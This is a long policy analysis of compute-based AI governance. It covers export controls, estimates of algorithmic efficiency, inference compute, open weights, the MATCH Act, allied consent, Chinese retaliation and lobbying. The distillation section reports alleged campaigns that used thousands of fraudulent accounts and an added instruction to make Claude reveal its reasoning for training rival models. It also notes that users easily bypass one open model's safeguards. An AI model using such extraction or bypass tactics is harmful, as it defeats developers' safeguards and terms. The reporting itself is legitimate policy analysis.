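Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a lab would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to many countries, even to a data centre it was renting. Holland & Knight notes that the rule's repeal in November 2026 also ended a foreign direct product rule that extended this control to some models trained abroad.

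The repeal changed little in practice, since BIS had never enforced the rule, but it removed a tool the government could have used to learn where American labs stored their most valuable models. Washington now relies mainly on the labs' own security and on laws against theft. The state laws help a little by making large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but they don't set a minimum standard of protection.

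An export licence requirement would not have stopped a hacker. It would have been most useful against a lab that wanted to move its weights to a country with weak security. The lack of such a requirement will matter more as American labs build more data centres abroad.

### Procurement and antitrust

Governments can also influence labs by buying from them. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that followed what he called "unbiased AI principles". The order concerned political neutrality, but agencies could require an outside audit or faster incident reports through the same kind of contract clause, without needing a new law. However, a lab can decline the contract. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements with four leading labs had a ceiling of $200 million each, a modest sum for companies that spend billions on compute.

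Antitrust authorities can demand information about the partnerships that give labs their chips. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to describe their investments and cloud agreements, without first accusing them of wrongdoing. Authorities could also block a merger or attach conditions to it. But these powers exist to protect competition, so a court might reject an attempt to use them for safety.

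Antitrust law can also discourage cooperation on safety. A lab is free to pause its own training, but rivals that agreed to pause together might face a lawsuit for restricting competition. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they would have to be careful about making any other agreements at those meetings.

A self-regulatory body under government supervision might reduce that risk, and Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Unlike the accord, it would bind all frontier developers, including those that had not volunteered, and its rules would have the force of law. Developers could appeal first to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that the body would write stifling rules.

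## Algorithmic efficiency and inference compute

Governments set many of their limits by amount of hardware or computation, such as 758 H100s at a data centre or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a training run. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and users can get more from a finished model by running it for longer. Both trends weaken limits that governments don't update.

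### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Suppose the training compute needed for some capability falls by a factor g every year. Then:

years until it falls by a factor F = ln F ÷ ln g

At 3x a year, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). Estimates of the annual rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard samples of text, then fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size, its training data and its year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which is a reduction of about 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. The formula assumes that all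 labs have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a critic's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

That estimate also leaves out everything developers do after pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included some of these later gains by combining scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. Their calculation was:

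annual fall in compute = e<sup>Δb ÷ k</sup>

Here k is the capability a model gains when its training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and Δb is the yearly improvement among leading models that extra compute doesn't explain. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6x a year. But k is estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Depending on the generation, the central estimate of the yearly fall is 4x, 5x or 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

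MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a capability index, it found the models that had reached that score with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed fell 16x a year on the median line and about 60x on a weighted average, though the author chose the weights subjectively. Individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x. One critic in the comments attributed the high estimates to two unusually inefficient models, but removing them only lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. The critic withdrew that point and agreed that 3x was too low, but still argued that the method overstates progress. Newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many use more compute when they answer, which training figures don't include.

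The last column of this table applies each rate to the remote-access rule. It gives the time until 758 H100s could do in 90 days what once took 32,500 of them.

| Estimate from | Fall per year | Years to fall tenfold | Years until 758 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 0.8 | 1.4 |
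| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's figures are for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because the follower knows it is possible and can often learn from the leader's model. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a control meant to keep a known capability out of reach. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

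### Gains that appear only at large scale

DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and that some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

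Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale by training small models with and without particular improvements. Earlier work had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested gave less than 10x at small scale, and they estimated from other studies that the rest would add less than another 10x. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, differed in that its advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, from about 6x at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

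This trend, projected to the scale of 2023 models, accounts for a gain of 3,360x. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data provided 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest experiments used only about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so projecting to 10<sup>23</sup> is a long extrapolation.

If they are right, developers with small clusters have gained much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. Chip controls that kept a developer from expanding its training runs would then also deny it many of the efficiency gains. But capabilities improved in the year before the Epoch AI newsletter without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that more easily, and a developer may need few chips to benefit from it.

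Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) also find that scale matters most for the leading models. Their paper, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the leading ones. The compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

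Below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% on one benchmark, after adjusting for guesses, fell 50-fold. This is weak evidence about dangerous abilities because the score is low and comes from a single benchmark. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared.

### Wider access and a continuing lead

Greater efficiency helps small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which a given capability becomes cheaper and more developers can afford it, and a performance effect, in which each developer can build a better model with the same budget. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

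Cheaper hardware adds to the access effect. The computing power a dollar buys grows 1.4x a year, doubling about every two years. Combined with a 3x yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this divides the cost of a given capability by 4.2 each year. At that rate, matching the capability of a $520 million training run would cost about $7 million three years later.

The consequences for a lead follow from a short calculation. Suppose a leader has R times as much training compute as a follower, both have equally good methods, and both increase their compute by a factor c each year. The follower then reaches each of the leader's capabilities after:

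lag in years = ln R ÷ ln (g × c)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year. With g = 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by ln 10 ÷ ln 15, or about ten months. If export controls stopped the follower's compute from growing at all, it would need 2.1 years to match the leader's present model, and the leader would be much further ahead by then.

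Chip controls can thus preserve a lead for as long as they preserve the difference in compute, but they can only delay access to a particular capability. A lead may be enough against a rival military, but not against dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability, such as help in designing a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers use the time before others catch up to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that this may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

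The performance effect also shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute has almost no advantage on that task.

### DeepSeek's cost claims

DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 and early 2025 became the best-known example of the access effect. In its December 2024 technical report for V3, the Chinese lab said the final training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the company said that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, had cost another $294,000. These figures do not represent the full cost of competing with American labs, though many people read them that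 way.

V3 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The usual approximation of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier and which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If efficiency improved 3x a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen about sevenfold over that time. V3 was also the better model, so the real improvement was larger, but it was well within the range of existing estimates. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year.

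DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that chip controls had failed. It used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the controls in force before then did not cover the chips it used. Its success is better evidence that such controls are unlikely to hold back any fixed level of capability for long. Epoch AI finds it unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, especially if it had learned from other companies' models.

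### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can learn from these outputs without repeating all of the teacher's training. In one early case, a student kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer that distils a competitor's model benefits from chips it did not buy or rent, and the usual estimates of training compute include only the compute used to train the student.

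American labs repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it had named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

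Anthropic says Alibaba's operators got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost 3 million requests a day, or over 800 each. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers without knowing it.

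OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked a core group of accounts to people connected with Moonshot. In October *The Information*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data that would prove the claims about Astra, and that similar outputs don't prove distillation.

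US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a September advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The article adds that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times reported on the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He attributed the claim to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic later included SenseTime among the seven labs it named. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from learning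 from Claude.

Even if the numbers are right, distillation replaces only part of a developer's compute. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, about 1% of V3's pre-training data. That is a lot of material for teaching a model to reason or write software, but the developer still needs a capable model to start with and the chips to train it. Distillation is also most useful for catching up, because a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do.

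Chip exporters cannot prevent distillation, but labs can make it harder. Anthropic says its new defences reduced extraction by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company still expects distillers to keep trying to get around its defences indefinitely, and that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to evade them. The distillers also spread their requests across cloud platforms and other labs, so one company's defences may send them elsewhere. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI.

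### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight release is an even simpler way around chip controls, since anyone who downloads a model benefits from the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. At the rates in the table above, efficiency gains would take 7 to 25 months to cut the cost of training a comparable model tenfold. Someone without a large cluster will therefore usually get a capability sooner by waiting for an open-weight release than by waiting until they can afford to train a model themselves.

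The four-month figure is an average across general tests, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. The figure also depends on a few developers continuing to publish their weights. Some open-weight models already have serious capabilities. CAISSI, a US government testing centre, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to have the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model so far, according to CNN Chile. Anthropic claims that Zhipu distilled some of those skills from American models and that users can easily bypass the model's safeguards. If the distillation claim is correct, Zhipu made skills taken from American models available to anyone who downloads its weights.

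The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett. A single server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, barely enough to hold them. A customer that stayed below the remote-access rule's limit could rent more than ninety such servers at one site. Barnett adds that nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model has been deleted, so a government cannot count on recalling a model.

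### Gaining capability after training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better when it can write more of them. A user can also run many copies at once and keep the best result, or split a task among them as a team of agents. All of this uses inference compute, which training compute thresholds do not cover.

Consider a model with 100 billion active parameters that a lab trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half the American states' threshold. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token:

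| Use of the model | Tokens | Inference FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Answer after long reasoning | 50,000 | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 1,000 such attempts in parallel | 50 million | 10<sup>19</sup> |

The parallel attempts use 100,000 times as much compute as the short answer, but only one five-millionth of the training compute. At 20% utilisation, they would take about 14 H100-hours and cost less than $100. A user may gladly pay that for a better chance of solving a problem whose solution is easy to check, such as finding a working software exploit.

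Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models matched older ones on science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. A reasoning model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could do as well on those tests as an older type trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Other techniques applied after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use tools, each usually give a gain equivalent to 5x to 30x more compute. New York's law counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, but an improvement that needs little compute adds little to the total.

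Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the chips' time. A lab could also collect useful attempts from a model already serving customers and train the next version on them.

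This complicates monitoring as well as accounting. Chips that generate attempts can exchange mostly text, so a cloud provider might mistake them for chips that serve customers. The proposed limits on data leaving each group of 128 chips would also hinder this kind of training less, because the attempts are small text files. New weights would still take many hours to arrive.

### Whether inference restores the importance of chips

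The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from pre-training to inference could derail governance based on training thresholds. He distinguished inference used to serve customers from inference used inside the lab to train the next model. If customers need a lot of compute to get the best results, open or stolen weights matter less, because few people can afford to run them at full strength. The first models to match human workers would also have less immediate impact if they were expensive to run. The effects of inference inside the lab are harder to predict. A lab could let a model reason at length, train a successor to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process, perhaps making rapid progress that outsiders would not see.

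Ord also expected inference to reduce the need for very large, high-power data centres, since separate copies of a model can run in different buildings. This would make big sites a less reliable sign of important AI work. But spreading copies out does not reduce the total number of chips, and Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of inference require a lot of compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that regulators already monitor.

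How much this helps depends on how many copies somebody needs. Take the same model with 100 billion active parameters, and suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second. At 20% utilisation, which is optimistic for long tasks, one H100 could support about 20 agents:

| Number of agents | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 1,200, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident | 60 |
| 15,000 | 758 |
| 1 million | 50,000 |

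A country that wanted a million AI workers for its companies or armed forces would need a large share of its chips to run them, so export controls would limit how many it could have. Cloud providers could also see the demand and cut off access. A criminal group that needed a thousand agents would stay far below any threshold a government is likely to set. Chip and cloud controls therefore still do much to limit the scale of AI use, but they do little to stop small groups from misusing a capable model. As inference becomes more efficient, each chip will support more agents.

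Automated AI research is probably the most important large-scale use of inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the supply of automated researchers as the number of chips multiplied by the research work each chip can do. With the number of chips fixed, research speeds up without limit only if AI systems both become more efficient and learn to do more of the tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. A lab with twice as many chips would begin with twice as many automated researchers, so restrictions on hardware would slow a rival at first. In simulations where progress sustains itself, however, the restrictions would only delay the acceleration. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, which could make chips a tighter constraint than it suggests.

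### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

A regulator may use a compute threshold to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, or to identify the few developers at the frontier. As methods improve, the threshold has to fall for the purpose of catching the ability, but it has to rise for the purpose of identifying the frontier. Starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the equivalent thresholds after three years would be:

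| Purpose | Assumption | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the same ability | Required compute falls 3x a year | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Catch the same ability | Falls 6x a year | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Catch the same ability | Falls 16x a year | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Identify the frontier | Largest training runs grow 5x a year | 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Even the highest of the three falling thresholds would miss DeepSeek's V3, and about 1,200 H100s could reach that threshold in 90 days. A regulator that followed a falling threshold would soon have to supervise universities and ordinary companies. A rising threshold is more practical, and the findings of Mertens and colleagues support using compute to identify the leaders, at least for pre-training. The regulator would then need other measures, such as tests before release and better defences, to deal with dangerous abilities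 that had spread to smaller models.

Barnett considers restricting the research itself, a more drastic remedy that he thinks governments would probably need if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can still advance the frontier, so it might be hard to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might not admit inspectors to classified projects. The restrictions would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

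## Allied consent, retaliation and lobbying as limits on control

A government may leave a technically strong control unused because the supplier is in another country, because the target could retaliate, or because companies that would lose sales persuade it not to act. For example, no Chinese company can yet replace ASML's immersion DUV machines in quantity, but ASML still sells some models to China and services the ones already there. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give the Netherlands and other allies a deadline to match much stricter American rules.

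### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in April 2026. As introduced, the bill would first require American officials to list the equipment that China cannot make in high volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The equipment list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and the tools that make vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials would then have 150 days to persuade allies to block all sales of that equipment to China. Allies would also have to deny the listed factories a much wider range of items and all servicing, including remote advice and software updates.

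If an ally did not comply, the United States would impose the restrictions on that ally's exporters itself. It would claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contained export-controlled American content or a chip made with American tools. It could also restrict parts without claiming authority over the finished machine. For example, ASML gets its DUV light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could limit what ASML does with them.

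A countrywide ban would be easier to enforce than the present rules, because officials would not have to check what each factory makes. It would also be less precise, since it would stop a Chinese plant from buying an immersion machine even to make chips for cars. The original text exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, which should protect the plants Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have there.

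The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version of the bill on 22 April. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* in Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that opposes the bill. The table compares the original bill with the committee's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) and with the Senate bill, as described in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

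| Version | Time for allies to match US rules | Possible extension | Licences to service listed factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced | 150 days | 90 days | Refused as a matter of policy |
| House committee text | 240 days | 60 days | Presumed refused |
| Senate bill | 150 days | 90 days | Refused as a matter of policy |

Any of these periods would give Chinese factories time to stockpile. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the shortest period (150 days) would end on 30 May 2027 and the longest (300 days) on 27 October. At its third-quarter rate, ASML would sell China another €3 billion of equipment in the shortest period and €6 billion in the longest.

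### How the bill reached the defence package

The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal broke, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). The scandal weakened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been perhaps the most influential opponent of tougher controls. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill. By 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it and the Chip Security Act in the package awaiting a vote.

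Eastland reports a late concession that would let toolmakers service restricted machines with American permission. This may not help ASML much if BIS refuses permission by default, as the House committee's text would require. The White House had reportedly also asked for the bill to cover only equipment for advanced chips. Reiners notes that even if the bill passes, the White House will have some discretion over how strictly to apply it.

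### Dutch and Japanese consent

Washington has persuaded the Dutch government before. In 2019 ASML was about to send an EUV machine to China, and the machine had too little American content for the United States to block the shipment. According to Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment before letting the licence lapse.

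In October 2023 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of two older models of ASML's immersion lithography machines because they contained American parts. ASML then struggled to get licences from two governments, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. The Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024 and copied the American wording into its own rules, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. Unilateral pressure therefore worked, but it covered only two models, and the Dutch trade minister could present the change as her own decision about Dutch security.

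A public deadline set by a foreign legislature will make that harder. The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, began lobbying against the bill in Washington in June (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). On 26 November he told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma (2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*), writing in the state-run Global Times and citing Reuters. Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States was demanding tighter controls from its allies while still letting some advanced AI chips go to China.

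Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

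ASML could lose a lot of revenue, though estimates differ. Its finance chief has said that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%, according to IO+, which would have been €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and puts all Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The finance chief's figure may exceed the service estimate because it also counts machines that Chinese factories would not buy if nobody could service them.

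Supporters of the bill think a fixed deadline would make American threats more credible. Amuse on X argues that it would also prevent better deals. For example, the Dutch might offer to stop servicing the best machines at several advanced Chinese plants immediately, and to share information about their users, if they could keep licensing sales to older factories case by case. Washington might gain more from this than from a broader ban that took effect months later, but the president could accept only if the Dutch rules had the same practical effect as the American ones. The Dutch might then prefer to keep lobbying Congress and hoping for weak enforcement.

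Japan's consent matters just as much. Nikon is the only established maker of immersion machines besides ASML, so Chinese factories could turn to it if only the Dutch complied. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, and the bill would also affect Tokyo Electron. The risk of retaliation gives Japan reason to hesitate. In 2024 Toyota reportedly told Japanese officials that China might cut off supplies of critical minerals if Japan restricted chipmaking equipment further.

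### How China can retaliate

China has a near-monopoly on gallium and also produces much of the world's germanium and most of its refined rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington announced new controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

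In 2025 Chinese retaliation helped get an American rule suspended. Ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, Beijing announced rare-earth controls modelled on the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made product could need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and Beijing also suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States.

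The same dispute hurt European companies. Reiners notes that China's 2025 rare-earth controls affected them even though Beijing was responding to American actions. China also blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. European carmakers relied on those chips, and trade resumed only as part of the truce.

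The MATCH Act could put ASML in breach of either American or Chinese law. Under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment in China if it abandons a contract because of another country's sanctions. An American order to stop servicing a factory could therefore expose ASML to Chinese penalties. China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law. Reiners expects Beijing to punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. He adds that European governments do not share the American aim of weakening China's AI industry.

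Governments can struggle to escape this pressure even with years of warning. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. According to the RealClearDefense opinion article *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), American defence trade associations were still trying in December 2026 to delay a ban on buying Chinese rare-earth magnets for the Pentagon. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027.

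### Lobbying in Washington

Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 showed how much one company could influence chip controls. With White House support, Nvidia led a campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy advanced AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the act, which might have helped them get chips sooner.

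Huang also lobbied the administration for months before it agreed to allow H200 sales (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He argued that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology. But the rule that allowed the sales included a condition much like the GAIN AI Act's, that exports to China must not delay American customers' orders.

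Nvidia was in a much weaker position by December 2026. The defence package now includes the AI Overwatch Act, Banks's latest bill, which would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a draft circulating in November that would have permanently banned the most advanced chips, so the sponsors may have compromised. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's export decisions.

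Toolmakers have mixed interests in export controls. American toolmakers already face stricter limits than their foreign rivals, so they could gain if allies adopted the same rules. A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. In October 2026, the trade association SEMI and two other business groups asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments. They warned that technical definitions fixed in law would go out of date and that rigid limits would encourage Chinese substitutes.

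### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, normally writes export rules itself. When it issued the remote-access rule in November, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had never seen that happen before. The White House may not have trusted Commerce to write the rule, or Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from it.

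The Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed was already under scrutiny. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

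BIS also has little money and few people to enforce its rules. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to administer all its controls, which cover many goods besides chips. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were more than twelve times that budget. In early 2025 BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

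BIS's workload is growing. It must now license chips for data centres around the world and review monthly reports from American companies. The MATCH Act would add annual reviews of equipment and factories, and applications to service machines. BIS makes up for its small staff partly by requiring exporters to check their customers, and it can also pressure host governments. According to the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

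### How consent differs between layers

| Layer | Foreign consent the United States needs | Main political obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Netherlands and Japan | Lost sales, sovereignty, Chinese retaliation |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | American companies' dependence on TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Korean companies' factories in China |
| Accelerator design | None for American designers | Nvidia's lobbying |
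| Cloud | Host countries, for data centres abroad | Cost to American cloud companies and host economies |
| Frontier labs | None for American labs | Labs' political influence and fear of losing to China |

Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence, has mostly cooperated with American controls. In 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list. But Washington could hardly punish TSMC for defying the controls by cutting off its supply of American equipment, because Nvidia and Apple would lose their main manufacturer.

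South Korea is more exposed to China. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and need American permission to bring controlled equipment into their factories there. BIS has granted that permission a year at a time since 2026. This gives Washington leverage over the two companies, but Beijing could retaliate against their factories.

The United States needs no ally's consent to regulate American cloud companies and labs, but those companies can influence the politicians who would regulate them. In 2025 technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million, which opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of respondents said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Congress had still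 passed no binding safety law for frontier labs by early December.

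## How controls at different layers reinforce or replace one another

The effect of a control at one layer depends on whether controls at other layers block the alternatives. A Chinese developer that cannot buy an Nvidia accelerator may be able to rent one in Malaysia. If the US government stops the rental, a smuggler may offer to sell the developer one.

### Compute as a sum of routes

A developer under export restrictions can get compute in four ways:

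total compute = domestic chips + legal purchases + diverted chips + rented chips

When a government closes one of these routes, the developer loses only the part it can't make up through the others:

net loss = amount blocked × (1 − s)

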